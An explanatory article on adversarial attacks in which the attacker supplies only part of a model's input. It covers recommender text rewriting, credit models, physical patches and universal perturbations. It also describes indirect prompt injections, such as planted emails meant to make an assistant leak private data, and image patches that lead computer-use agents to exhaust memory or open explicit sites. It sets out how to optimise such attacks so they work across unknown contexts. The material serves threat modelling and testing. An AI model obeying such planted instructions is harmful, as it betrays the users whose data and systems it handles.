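# Adversarial attacks that must work across unknown surrounding inputs

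## What changes when the attacker supplies only part of the input

An adversarial attack gives a machine-learning model an input designed to make it err. Much of the research assumes the attacker can alter everything the model reads; *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a paper on detecting such attacks, states this assumption explicitly. But deployed models often read material from several parties at once. An attacker who writes only one portion has to guess at the rest, and needs that portion to work whatever the rest turns out to be.

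A shopping site ranks its products with a recommender system, a model that predicts how much each shopper will like each item from product descriptions and the shopper's past behaviour. A seller can rewrite a description but cannot see any shopper's history. In *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024) studied a seller who wants a new description that raises an item's score for every user, but who cannot change the price, the image, other sellers' text or the model itself. They used a language model to rewrite the descriptions and tested them on a dataset of Amazon books with about 28,000 users. On a recommender called HybridMF, the mean rank of the chosen books across all users went from 542.5 to 366.0 (lower is better) when the attacker could inspect the model, and to 385.0 when it could not. On another, FDSA, whose scores depend heavily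 on an item's identity and less on its text, the attacker who could not inspect the model improved the mean rank only from 550.4 to 540.1. The attack's success therefore depends a lot on how much weight the model gives to the text the attacker writes.

The part the attacker supplies is the controlled part, *a*, and everything else the model reads is the surrounding input, *u*. The model's output is a function of both, *f(a, u)*. For the seller, *a* is the description and *u* is the shopper's history and the site's other data. The attacker neither sees nor sets *u*. A fixed attack uses one value of *a*, chosen in advance, against every *u*. An attacker who knew each *u* could compute a new *a* for each one, which is an easier task called an informed attack.

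### Losses, gradients and access

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that someone designed to cause a mistake but that looks to a human like a valid input. In a famous example, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence after someone added a faint pattern of noise to it.

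To find such a pattern, the attacker needs a loss, which is a number computed from the model's output that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the label "gibbon", a common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that label. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number in the input, the rate at which the loss changes as that number rises. In an attack on an image, the attacker lowers the loss by repeatedly changing each pixel slightly in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry, then recomputing the gradient. An attacker who supplies only *a* can use only the entries for *a*, and in general those entries also depend on *u*, because the model computes its output from both. Text can't be changed by tiny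 amounts, so attackers try whole words or rewritten sentences and keep the ones that lower the loss.

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs, but can estimate the gradient by observing how small input changes affect them, or train an imitation of the model and attack that, as Oh and colleagues did in their second setting. Some studies add an intermediate grey-box level, such as access to output probabilities. These terms all describe the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who has downloaded a public model knows every parameter of *f* but may know nothing about the *u* in somebody else's conversation.

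### Instructions planted in what a model reads

A language model continues the text it is given, which is called its context. In an assistant, the context contains the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the user's latest request and anything the system has fetched, such as web pages or emails. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, say this mixture leaves models vulnerable to injected instructions because current models do not perfectly distinguish instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not.

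Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve. They can leave these on a public page for a search to find, or send them by email. In a test on the Bing Chat sidebar, text invisible to a human visitor still affected the model. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which an employer asks a model to summarise a candidate's strengths and weaknesses and the CV contains an order to recommend that candidate. Here the CV is the attacker's part of the input, *a*, and the unknown part, *u*, is the employer's wording and anything else the employer's system puts in front of the model.

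### Four facts about the attacker

A threat model is a statement of what the tester assumes an attacker can do. When the attacker supplies only part of the input, four facts determine most of the threat model.

Attacks differ in what the attacker controls and how it may change it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes limits ranging from changes that no human could detect, through inputs that merely must not look suspicious, to inputs under no constraint at all. For example, a seller's description has to read like a description, while an email that only the assistant will open can contain almost anything. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also points out that an attacker who reaches the model through a camera or microphone cannot set the exact numbers that the model receives.

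The attacker usually knows something about *u*, even when *u* is called unknown. The attacker that Shi and colleagues describe may know what the user habitually asks for and what kinds of data the assistant retrieves, but does not have the private data or the earlier conversation.

An attacker can tailor an attack to the surrounding input only if they see that input before choosing their own part. In *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations* (2020), the attacker prepares one pattern of changes in advance and applies it to arbitrary network traffic, so that a traffic-analysis model gives wrong results for flows the attacker never inspected.

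Finally, a threat model should specify whether the attacker can probe the model while preparing and whether it can repeat the attack on the real target. The competition paper separates black-box attackers who can query the model from those who cannot. The latter must build an attack that fools most models.

Four systems show how much the answers differ: the recommender described above, a credit model, a camera system, and the mail assistant that Shi and colleagues test. The credit model comes from *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022). A financial-technology firm and a bank hold different features of the same customers, and a joint model scores each customer without either party sharing its data with the other. The camera system must recognise an object on which someone has stuck a printed pattern.

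| System | What the attacker controls (*a*) | What it knows about *u* | When it must commit | Whether it may try again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | One product's description | Public product data, but no shopper's history | On publishing the text | Yes; it can look up the item's rank and edit |
| Credit model | One firm's features for a customer | A few sample records from the other firm, or only the range of each feature | Before the joint prediction | It can rehearse on a few colluding customers |
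| Camera | The printed surface | The plausible range of distances, angles and light | On printing | Only by printing again; simulation is cheap |
| Mail assistant | The text of one email | Perhaps the user's usual request | On sending | It can rehearse on the model, and send more mail at some risk of notice |

In the camera row, distance and light (*u*) act on the printed surface (*a*) before the model receives anything, so the two are not separate fields. The notation still fits because the output depends on one thing the attacker fixed and another it did not. In the mail assistant row, the output the attacker wants also varies with *u*. The recommender's attacker wants a high rank beside every *u*, and the credit model's attacker wants the same label every time. The mail attacker wants the assistant to send out a piece of private information contained in *u*, so it has to write an instruction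 that refers to something it has never seen. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models of that name, rates this as harder than getting generic unaligned replies from a model, because a single injection has to work across different conversation histories.

### Why an attack tuned to one surrounding input fails on the next

Suppose the credit model adds a contribution from each party and approves the customer when the total is above zero. The bank's record contributes −2 for one customer and −5 for another. A firm that knows only the first record can get approval by raising its own contribution to 2.1. With the second record, the same features give a total of −2.9, so the attack fails. To get approval with either record, the firm would need to raise its contribution above 5, for example to 5.1.

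In this additive model, the tuned attack pushes in the right direction but not far enough. A neural network mixes *a* with *u*, so the right direction can also depend on *u*. An edit that lowers the loss alongside one *u* may raise it alongside another.

Pang and colleagues made ordinary adversarial examples, each aimed at one of the bank's records, and counted how many forced the chosen label on at least 95% of the bank's records. On a dataset of credit customers, 13.0% did, compared with 87.6% of the inputs the researchers had built to work across records. The averages over six datasets were 3.44% and 58.79%. I would not attribute the whole gap to tuning for a single *u*, because the ordinary examples came from a quick gradient method and the others from a search over many rounds.

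Random inputs also did better than the tuned ones, at 52.7% on the credit data and 10.63% on average, so tuning an attack to a single record can be less effective than choosing inputs at random.

The same thing happens when the unknown part is text. In *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024) altered images slightly so that a model that takes both images and text would answer "unknown" to any question about them. Here *a* is the image and *u* is the question, or prompt. They counted a success only when the output matched the target word exactly. On an open version of the Flamingo model, images tuned to one prompt succeeded in 22% of cases overall, but in only 5% when the prompt asked for a caption. Tuning to ten prompts raised the overall rate to 62%. A method that also distorted the prompts during the search, to make the attacker's task harder, reached 74%. Adding undistorted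 prompts beyond ten helped little.

If an attack tuned to one surrounding input *u* fails on others, that gives a tester weak evidence that the model is safe, because the attack was not optimized to work across the different inputs it would meet in deployment. Tuning on ten prompts instead of one nearly tripled the success rate against the same model.

### Poisoning, and attacks by the user

Poisoning is a different problem because the attacker changes the model itself by adding material to its training data. Oh and colleagues contrast their seller's attack, which targets a model that has already been trained, with older "shilling" attacks on recommenders, which inject fake user profiles full of invented clicks. The credit attack also begins only after training.

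Terminology does not always distinguish poisoning a model from supplying part of its input. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, classes both poisoned tuning data and injected retrieved text as indirect injection. A workable test is whether the attack changes the model's parameters, but this distinction is less clear for services that keep adjusting the model to incoming inputs. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) examines such a service, where the attacker's inputs share a batch with other users' inputs, which the attacker can neither see nor change. The attacker's inputs alter the parameters, as poisoned data would, and must also work alongside an unknown *u*.

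Shi and colleagues call an attack by the user a direct prompt injection. One type is the jailbreak, which aims to get past a model's safety training. The user writes the whole prompt except the operator's standing instructions, so very little of *u* is left. The user can also read each reply and rephrase until something works. A model that resists jailbreaks may still obey instructions injected by someone else. Shi and colleagues argue that even a perfectly safe model could obey one, because a request to forward some emails, for example, breaks no content rule and is proper when it comes from the user.

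### From single images to unknown text

Attacks on learned models are older than deep learning, and Wiyatno and colleagues point to early work on spam filters. Modern work began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that barely visible changes to an image could make a deep network misclassify it. Early methods computed a separate change for each image, but by 2017 researchers had universal perturbations, single changes that mislead a model when added to many different images. Attacks on physical objects faced a similar problem, because the attacker can't control how the object is viewed. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) found that a car would misread an altered stop sign only from a small range of distances. It suggested that adversarial examples might become just a curiosity unless someone could build one that worked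 in most viewing conditions. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) did so with expectation over transformation, a method that optimises over many random views at once. A classifier labelled the resulting 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, but labelled a baseball an espresso in only 59. Later attacks had to work alongside unknown text, including the planted instructions of Greshake and colleagues (2023) and the images of Luo and colleagues (2024), which had to keep their effect with any prompt. *GhostPrompt* (2026) instead looks for one text prompt that keeps its effect beside many different images.

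## Writing down the attacker's objective

An attacker who cannot fit *a* to each surrounding input can still choose the *a* that does best on average. Written out, the problem is to

minimise E[ loss(*a*, *u*) ] over all *a* in *A*, where *u* follows the distribution *P*.

*A* is the set of values the attacker may use, such as descriptions that a shop would publish or emails under a certain length. *P* is the true distribution, which gives how often each surrounding input occurs in actual use, and E is the average weighted by those frequencies. loss(*a*, *u*) is the attacker's loss for the output *f(a, u)*, and its average over *u* is the expected loss of the fixed attack *a*.

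*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) sets up the same problem for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email. A composition function places the attacker's text inside a retrieved email or document, and the rest of the input consists of the system prompt, the user's query and the tool definitions. The basic attack maximises the probability of a target output in one such context. The universal attack uses a single text for *k* test cases, each with its own context and target. This list of cases takes the place of *P*, and letting the target vary covers attacks like the one on the mail assistant. The paper also points out that *u* can help the attacker, because the agent's input typically already contains the tool-calling conventions that a working attack relies on.

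### True success and the surrogate loss

Usually the attacker wants a yes-or-no outcome, such as the bank approving the customer or the assistant forwarding the message. Let success(*a*, *u*) be 1 if this happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its average over *u* is the success rate, which a tester should report. The success rate is hard to optimise directly because a tiny change in *a* nearly always leaves the outcome unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The attacker instead minimises a smooth surrogate loss, such as the negative log-probability of the target output.

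Most deployed language models choose their words partly at random, so the same *a* may succeed on one run and fail on the next, even with the same *u*. Each pair therefore has a probability of success, *p(a, u)*, and the success rate is the average of *p(a, u)* over *u*.

A surrogate objective can improve while the attack gets no better. Many attacks on safety training maximise the probability that a reply begins with a chosen agreeable phrase. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where that probability exceeded 60% but the model still gave a harmless answer. When the attack instead optimised a score for the whole reply, its success rate against one defended model rose from 2% to 50%. A tester using only the first objective would have thought that model nearly immune.

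### A model with one number on each side

Suppose a model outputs yes whenever *a* + *u* is above 0, and the attacker wants a yes. Let *u* be normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The attack succeeds when *u* is greater than −*a*, which has probability Φ(*a* − 1), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

An *a* just above 1 outweighs the typical *u* of −1, but it succeeds only about 50% of the time, because *u* is below −1 for half of all surrounding inputs. Raising *a* to 2 increases the success rate to Φ(1), or 84%. The attacker needs *a* = 2.645 to succeed 95% of the time and 3.326 to succeed 99% of the time. Stopping just above 1 minimises the loss at the average *u*, but the objective is to minimise the average loss over *u*.

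Success in this model always rises with *a*, so the best fixed attack is the largest *a* that *A* allows, which is 2 if *a* cannot exceed 2. If *u* never fell below −3, any *a* above 3 would succeed alongside every *u*, making it a dominating input.

### What it is worth to know the surrounding input

An informed attacker sees *u* before choosing *a*. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction. It calls an attack static if it uses one text for all questions and dynamic if it adapts to each question, and it tests only static attacks.

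The best fixed attack can never have a higher success rate than the informed attacker. To see why, take any fixed attack *a* and any surrounding input *u*. The informed attacker could use that same *a* or something better, so

success(*a*, *u*) ≤ max over *a′* of success(*a′*, *u*).

Averaging both sides over *u* preserves the inequality. Since it holds for every *a* in *A*, it holds for the best one:

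max over *a* of E[ success(*a*, *u*) ] ≤ E[ max over *a′* of success(*a′*, *u*) ].

The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima. The argument works only if both attackers have the same *A* and face the same *P*.

The gap between a fixed attack and an informed attacker can be wide. Suppose two surrounding inputs are equally likely, and the attack "left" works only with the first and "right" only with the second. Using either attack every time, or choosing between them by coin toss, succeeds 50% of the time, while the informed attacker always succeeds.

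The gap can also be zero. In the one-number model with *a* limited to 2, the informed attacker and the fixed attack *a* = 2 both succeed exactly when *u* is above −2, which happens 84% of the time. Their success rates match because the attack has to push in the same direction for every *u*. The informed attacker's advantage here is that it can use smaller values. With no limit on *a*, it can always succeed by using the smallest value that works for each *u*, which averages about 1.08, while the fixed attack needs 2.645 to succeed 95% of the time.

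*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) uses this kind of bound in a related problem, where an attacker poisons a stream of training data by changing its labels while a model learns from it. The attacker faces similar uncertainty because it doesn't know what data will come next. The paper also considers a "clairvoyant" attacker that knows the entire future stream, which it calls unrealistic and uses as an upper bound on what any attacker could achieve. A well-calibrated greedy attacker, which looks only one training step ahead, could do as well as the clairvoyant one, so knowing the future helped little in that setting.

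A tester can therefore use the informed attack's success rate as an upper bound for fixed attacks under the same limits. If the informed attack rarely succeeds, a fixed attack has little chance. This bound is only guaranteed for the best possible informed attack, which real searches often miss. If a fixed attack beats the informed attack in an experiment, the search for the informed attack was too weak, and its result is not an upper bound.

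The surrounding inputs that defeat a fixed attack may be harder to attack by any method. In *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019), a single change added to many images succeeded on about 80% of them. Attacks tailored to individual images also needed many more steps on the images where the shared change failed.

### Choosing the criterion

A fixed attack can be scored by its expected loss, but other reasonable scores can rank the same two attacks in the opposite order. Suppose attack X succeeds with probability 0.99 on 90% of surrounding inputs and 0.01 on the rest, while attack Y succeeds with probability 0.8 on all of them. X has the higher average success probability (0.892 versus 0.8), but Y has the higher worst-case success probability (0.8 versus 0.01).

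| Criterion | Attack X | Attack Y | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.892 | 0.8 | X |
| Mean log loss (lower is better) | 0.470 | 0.223 | Y |
| Success on the worst input | 0.01 | 0.8 | Y |
| 5% quantile of success | 0.01 | 0.8 | Y |
| 20% quantile of success | 0.99 | 0.8 | X |

The log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the success probability. The 5% quantile is the success probability that an attack reaches on all but the worst 5% of inputs. Throughout, "worst" means worst for the attacker.

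Y has the lower mean log loss because log loss is so high when failure is nearly certain. The 10% of inputs on which X fails contribute 0.461 of X's 0.470. Such inputs also have a large influence during a search, because the gradient of −log *p* is the gradient of *p* divided by *p* (with the sign reversed). An input at 0.01 therefore contributes a gradient with respect to *a* 99 times as large as that of an equally sensitive input at 0.99. As a result, an attacker who minimises log loss puts much of the effort into the inputs on which the attack is least likely to succeed.

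A low mean log loss guarantees a high success rate, provided the loss measures the probability of true success. If the mean log loss is *L*, mean success is at least *e* to the power −*L*. For X, this guarantees at least 62.5%, and the actual figure is 89.2%. A high success rate gives no useful guarantee of a low mean log loss. If the success probability on X's bad inputs fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, its mean log loss would rise from 0.47 to 1.39, but its mean success would fall only to 89.1%.

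The choice of objective also depends on whether the attacker can try again. With one attempt per person, X reaches more people. With two independent attempts beside the same *u*, Y succeeds at least once 96% of the time and X only 90.2%, because a second attempt hardly helps on the inputs where X almost always fails. Mean success therefore suits an attacker with a single chance, but one who can send more mail may do better with an attack that has lower mean success and varies less across surrounding inputs.

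The mean success rate may not show a system's operator which users are at risk. Under X, nine users in ten are almost certain to be victims, while the tenth is almost safe. When resources allow, testers should report both the mean and how success varies across surrounding inputs.

### Universal perturbations

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for a single pattern *v* that changes a classifier's label on most natural images when added to them. The pattern must stay within a size limit, and it must change the label of a random image *x* with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the attacker chooses. Any pattern that meets both conditions is acceptable.

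Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image across the classifier's decision boundary and adds that change to the pattern. If the pattern then exceeds the size limit, the algorithm shrinks it back to the limit. It goes through the whole set again until the pattern changes enough labels.

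The search used 10,000 images and could change each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The resulting patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 other images, depending on the network. These figures were within two percentage points of those on the search images. On GoogLeNet, a pattern found with only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed the labels of more than 30% of new images. The altered images mostly ended up with a few dominant labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would explain why one pattern can give so many different images the same label. The percentages are not quite error rates, because they count any changed label, including a wrong label that becomes right.

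A universal perturbation fits the general objective if *u* is the original image, *a* is the pattern and the model's input is *u* + *a*. The pattern may change every pixel, but only slightly, whereas the seller or email sender may write almost anything, but only in the product description or email. The problems also differ in what counts as a model failure. A faint pattern should not affect a photograph's label, so any change is suspect, but a product description should affect the product's rank, so a tester has to define how much influence is too much before counting successes.

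Later work mostly replaced the threshold with an average. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) maximises the classifier's average training loss over the images, which pushes them towards wrong labels. It uses ordinary gradient steps on small batches and was 13 times faster than the original algorithm. The result depended heavily on the optimiser. On a classifier with 95.2% accuracy on clean images, the pattern from plain gradient steps reduced accuracy to 42.56%, while those from three other update rules reduced it to between 13% and 14%. Testing with plain gradient steps alone would therefore have greatly underestimated the attack.

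The attacker wants a high average loss across images, but log loss has no upper limit, so one image with an enormous loss could dominate the average while the rest were still classified correctly. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at a fixed value. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) uses the same average and the same kind of cap.

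Capping each input's loss can also make a surrogate track the success rate more closely when the attacker wants a low loss. With a cap of 2, the mean log loss of attack X falls from 0.470 to 0.209, below Y's 0.223, so the capped loss ranks X above Y, as mean success does. However, inputs whose loss is above the cap contribute no gradient, so the search stops working on them. Early in a search for a specific target output, nearly all inputs may be above the cap.

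Not knowing *u* also makes the attack harder for universal perturbations, as it did in the one-number model. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier universal patterns for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, typically allowed changes of 10 per pixel. Changes of 2 often do considerable damage when the attacker can tailor them to each image.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, compared the average with the worst case. They divided test images into small groups and looked for one pattern per group. One method minimised the attacker's average loss over the group. The other minimised a weighted average, repeatedly shifting weight towards the images with the highest loss, with a penalty for moving away from equal weights. The second method approaches the first as the penalty grows, and minimises only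 the highest loss in the group if there is no penalty.

On groups of ten small photographs, the averaging method fooled a network called VGG16 on 85.86% of images and on all ten images in 22.40% of groups. The weighted method fooled it on fewer images, 79.07%, but on all ten in 30.80% of groups. This is the trade-off between X and Y in a real model, but it does not always appear. On another network, LeNetV2, the weighted method did better on both measures, fooling the network on 82.85% of images rather than 72.02%, and on all ten in 25.10% of groups rather than 8.90%, so the averaging search had evidently not found the best average. Each pattern only had to work on the ten images used to find it, so these figures compare the two criteria and do not measure success on unknown inputs.

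### Training against harder surroundings

*GhostPrompt* applies a worst-case idea to text. An attacker publishes a prompt template that other people will use with their own pictures, so *a* is a suffix at the end of the prompt and *u* is the picture. The researchers first write the expected loss over all pictures, and then call it intractable to optimise directly. In its place they minimise

E[ max over *d* of loss(*a*, *u* + *d*) ],

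where *d* is a change to the picture that makes the suffix work as badly as possible.

The new objective still averages over pictures. It takes the maximum only over altered versions of each picture, because a worst case over every conceivable picture would probably defeat any suffix. If *d* = 0 is permitted, this maximum can't be lower than the loss on the unaltered picture, so the objective is an upper bound on the expected loss. In practice the bound is only approximate, because the algorithm estimates the maximum by taking one step to make the picture harder after every few steps that improve the suffix.

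When the attacker wanted the reply "too late", *GhostPrompt*'s suffix succeeded on 58% of a set of everyday photographs with MiniGPT-4, compared with 39% for a baseline that averaged gradients over several unaltered pictures. On LLaVA-v1.5, the figures were 34% and 30%. The baseline also used a different method to search for words, so some of the difference may be unrelated to the harder pictures. In a more direct test of the pictures' effect, the success rate of a suffix optimised over 1,000 ordinary pictures rose quickly and then levelled off well below *GhostPrompt*'s, which suggests that adding more pictures of the same kind would not have raised it to that level.

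*GhostPrompt* also shows another way to handle the limits in *A*. To make the suffix read like normal text, it adds a penalty for unlikely wording to the loss instead of strictly excluding such wording. The penalty lowered the suffix's success rate on the model BLIP-2 only slightly, from 61.3% to 59.7%. Because a penalty still allows unlikely wording when it helps the attack succeed, a tester who assumes that a filter will block odd text should check the final suffix against that filter.

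### Acting on some prompts and leaving others alone

Luo and colleagues designed their images to get the answer "unknown" to every question. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) aimed to block only some answers. Their "attacker" is a person who posts a photograph and wants to stop models from revealing private details, such as someone's age, while still letting them say whether there is a building in the background. Again *a* is the image and *u* is the question, but the desired output now depends on the kind of question.

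The general objective allows for this, because the loss may depend on *u*. The loss measures how far the reply is from "unknown" for a private question, and how far it is from the model's reply to the original image for a general question. ProAda alternates between private and general questions, with nine updates on private questions for each update on a general one. It also distorts the private questions during the search to make them harder, and uses a small classifier to reject distortions that would turn a private question into a harmless one.

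On 200 images, ProAda got "unknown" for 93.0% of private questions and preserved 92.4% of answers to general ones. CroPA, which distorts questions as Luo and colleagues did but doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, got "unknown" for 93.8% of private questions and preserved only 43.1% of general answers. The weighting also matters. With equal numbers of updates, ProAda got "unknown" for 80.6% of private questions and preserved 95.5% of general answers.

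The evaluation included the 20% of private questions used in the search. This overlap can't explain much of the 93.0% overall success rate, because even if the attack succeeded on every question used in the search, it must have succeeded on about 91% of the others.

A single score for a two-part objective is easy to misread. An untouched photograph would preserve every general answer and block no private question, so it would score 50% on an equal average. Bai and colleagues saw something close to this when they tried ProAda's images on InstructBLIP, a model they had not used in the search. The images preserved 98.0% of general answers, but only 9.6% of private questions got the reply "unknown". The 98.0% mostly reflects how little effect the images had. Their main comparison also averages three columns, two of which measure success on private questions, so it gives those questions twice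 the weight of general ones. With equal weights, the version of CroPA they optimised on private questions alone would score 73.3% rather than the published 79.7%.

### When attacks have costs

None of the criteria so far say how much success is worth or what an attack costs. Adversarial risk analysis, a method for making decisions against an opponent, includes both. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, apply it to systems that detect fraud or spam. Their attacker holds a malicious item and can alter it before the classifier sees it. If *p* is the probability that the classifier catches the altered item, the attacker chooses the attack *a* with the highest expected utility:

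*p* × (utility if caught) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if missed),

where both utilities include the cost of carrying out *a*. The attacker may be unsure of *p* itself, but the formula is linear in *p*, so only the attacker's average estimate of it matters.

This attacker sees the whole item but is unsure how the classifier will respond. In a fixed attack, the uncertainty comes from the surrounding input *u* instead, but it enters the formula in the same way, with 1 − *p* becoming the success rate over surrounding inputs. With one attempt and fixed gains, the expected-utility objective is therefore mean success minus the cost.

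Suppose the attacker in the one-number model gains 1 from a yes and loses 0.3 for each unit of *a*, where *a* is at least 0. The attacker then maximises Φ(*a* − 1) − 0.3*a*, and the best choice is about 1.75, which succeeds 77% of the time. If the loss per unit is 0.4, the best choice is 0, because an extra unit of *a* never adds as much as 0.4 to the success rate. The model still outputs yes 16% of the time without any attack. A tester who measured only the 95% success rate that an attacker could reach with *a* = 2.645 would overestimate the danger in both cases.

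The defender rarely knows the attacker's costs and gains. Earlier game-theoretic work often assumed that each side knew the other's, which Naveiro and colleagues consider unrealistic in security. Their defender assigns probability distributions to the attacker's utilities and beliefs, draws many samples from them, and works out the best attack for each sample. The defender then estimates the probability of a particular attack as the share of samples in which it is best. In the one-number model, a defender who thought costs of 0.3 and 0.4 were equally likely would expect *a* = 1.75 half the time and no attack the other half. When an item arrives, the classifier weights every original that an attacker could have turned into it by the estimated probability of that alteration.

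The attacker's belief about the classifier is the hardest quantity to estimate, because a clever attacker will allow for the defender expecting an attack, and the defender may anticipate that in turn. Naveiro and colleagues stop this chain of reasoning at the level where the defender has no further information, and use a deliberately vague distribution there. The resulting estimates depend on those assumptions, so a defender who relies on the estimates should check how much the classifier's decisions change under different guesses about the attacker.

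## Choosing a distribution to stand in for the unknown inputs

The attacker's objective averages over the true distribution *P*, but few attackers or testers can sample from it. An outsider cannot see other people's conversations or screens. The operator of a new product has no logs. The operator of an existing product may have logs, but privacy rules can limit who reads them, and the logs come from past users of an older version of the system.

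*P* also covers only cases where the model receives the attacker's part. People who upload a particular photograph to a chatbot are not a random sample of its users, and the photograph affects what they ask. For example, people who upload a picture of an unfamiliar landmark are likely to ask where it is. Even logs of every conversation would therefore need filtering before they described *P*.

Attackers and testers sample from a stand-in distribution, *Q*, instead. To see how much a poor choice can matter, suppose *Q* omits a share *m* of the surrounding inputs that occur in use and matches *P* on the rest. Then

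success under *P* = (1 − *m*) × success under *Q* + *m* × success on the omitted inputs.

If *m* is 30% and an attack succeeds on 90% of inputs from *Q*, its success rate in use could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. Drawing more inputs from *Q* does not narrow that range.

### Sources of stand-in cases

Logs are usually the best source when a tester can get them, because each record shows which features occurred together. An attacker may also have a small log, such as conversations with its own copy of the assistant.

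Public data is easier to get, but whoever compiled it had another purpose. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. They took user requests from Windows Agent Arena, a public benchmark of 154 tasks in 12 domains, using one task from each domain for the search and a different one for the test. This gives every domain the same weight, regardless of how often people ask agents to do that kind of task.

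Language models can write cases in any quantity and at any length, which is useful for conversations because real ones are private. Shi and colleagues used synthetic conversations to test Gemini. However, generated cases may share the writing habits of the model that produced them, such as complete, polite questions in standard English. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, used one model to write the questions for their search and two others to write the held-out questions, so their results were less likely to depend on one model's style.

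Sometimes the attacker knows only the range of each feature, as one firm may with another firm's data. Attacks on cameras often use ranges too. For example, *Vision Transformers* (2025) optimises patches while rotating them by up to 20 degrees either way, scaling them to between 25% and 125% of their original size, and making small random changes to brightness, contrast and noise. A range doesn't specify how often each value occurs, so the attacker still has to choose the frequencies.

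The result of drawing every value equally often depends on which quantity is drawn, so a uniform distribution is not automatically neutral. Suppose a car approaches a sign at constant speed, from 100 metres away to 10, taking pictures at a constant rate. The sign's apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance, so the sign appears at less than 30% of its maximum size in 74% of the pictures. If a tester instead draws the apparent size uniformly between 10% and 100% of the maximum, only 22% of the cases are that small. An attack that fails on small signs would look much stronger in this test than on the road.

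### What varies and what stays fixed

Once the tester has a source of cases, they can list everything the model reads and decide which parts *Q* should vary. The agent that Aichberger and colleagues attacked reads the user's request, the operator's instructions, a record of its earlier steps, the screenshot, and a list of the buttons and text on the screen, which a separate program called the screen parser makes. The attacker can alter only a patch covering about one-seventh of the screenshot, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a social media post.

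The search varied the request and the rest of the screenshot, but kept the operator's instructions, the parser and, in most experiments, the model fixed. In the screenshots, desktop icons never covered the patch, and the attacker's post always came first in the feed.

An attack's success rate may not hold when a part of the system that was fixed during the search changes. When Aichberger and colleagues switched to a parser that the search had not used, the success rate of a desktop patch designed to make the computer run out of memory fell from 89% to 36%, and that of one designed to open an explicit website fell from 90% to 24%. In a social media post, the memory attack fell from 75% to 29% and the website attack from 84% to 71%. These figures are for requests and screens not used in the search, with the model sampling words from its unmodified probabilities. A patch they optimised on three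 related models did not transfer effectively to a fourth.

A tester can reasonably fix anything that is constant, such as the instructions that an operator gives to every user's assistant, and anything that varies between targets if the attacker can find out its value. For example, an attacker who learns from a product's documentation which parser it uses doesn't need a patch that also works with other parsers. If the tester varies the parser anyway, the search has to solve a harder problem than the real attacker would, and the system may look safer than it is.

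### Features that depend on each other

The distribution needs to reflect how features depend on one another as well as how each one varies. In the additive credit model, the bank and the firm each contribute a number, and the customer is approved if the total is above zero. Suppose every customer has exactly one loan, a mortgage for half of them and a car loan for the other half. The bank's record has a field for each kind of loan. Each field contributes −3 if the customer has that loan and +1 if not, so the bank's contribution is always −2. A firm that raises its own contribution to 2.1 therefore gets the customer approved every time.

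An attacker or tester who knows only that half of customers have each kind of loan might fill in the two fields independently:

| Mortgage | Car loan | Bank's contribution | Share of real customers | Share of sampled cases | Does 2.1 succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −2 | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| No | Yes | −2 | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | −6 | 0% | 25% | No |
| No | No | +2 | 0% | 25% | Yes |

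Half of the sampled cases never occur, so the attack's measured success rate is 75% even though it works on every real customer. To succeed on all the sampled cases, an attacker would have to raise the firm's contribution above 6, which would gain them nothing in practice.

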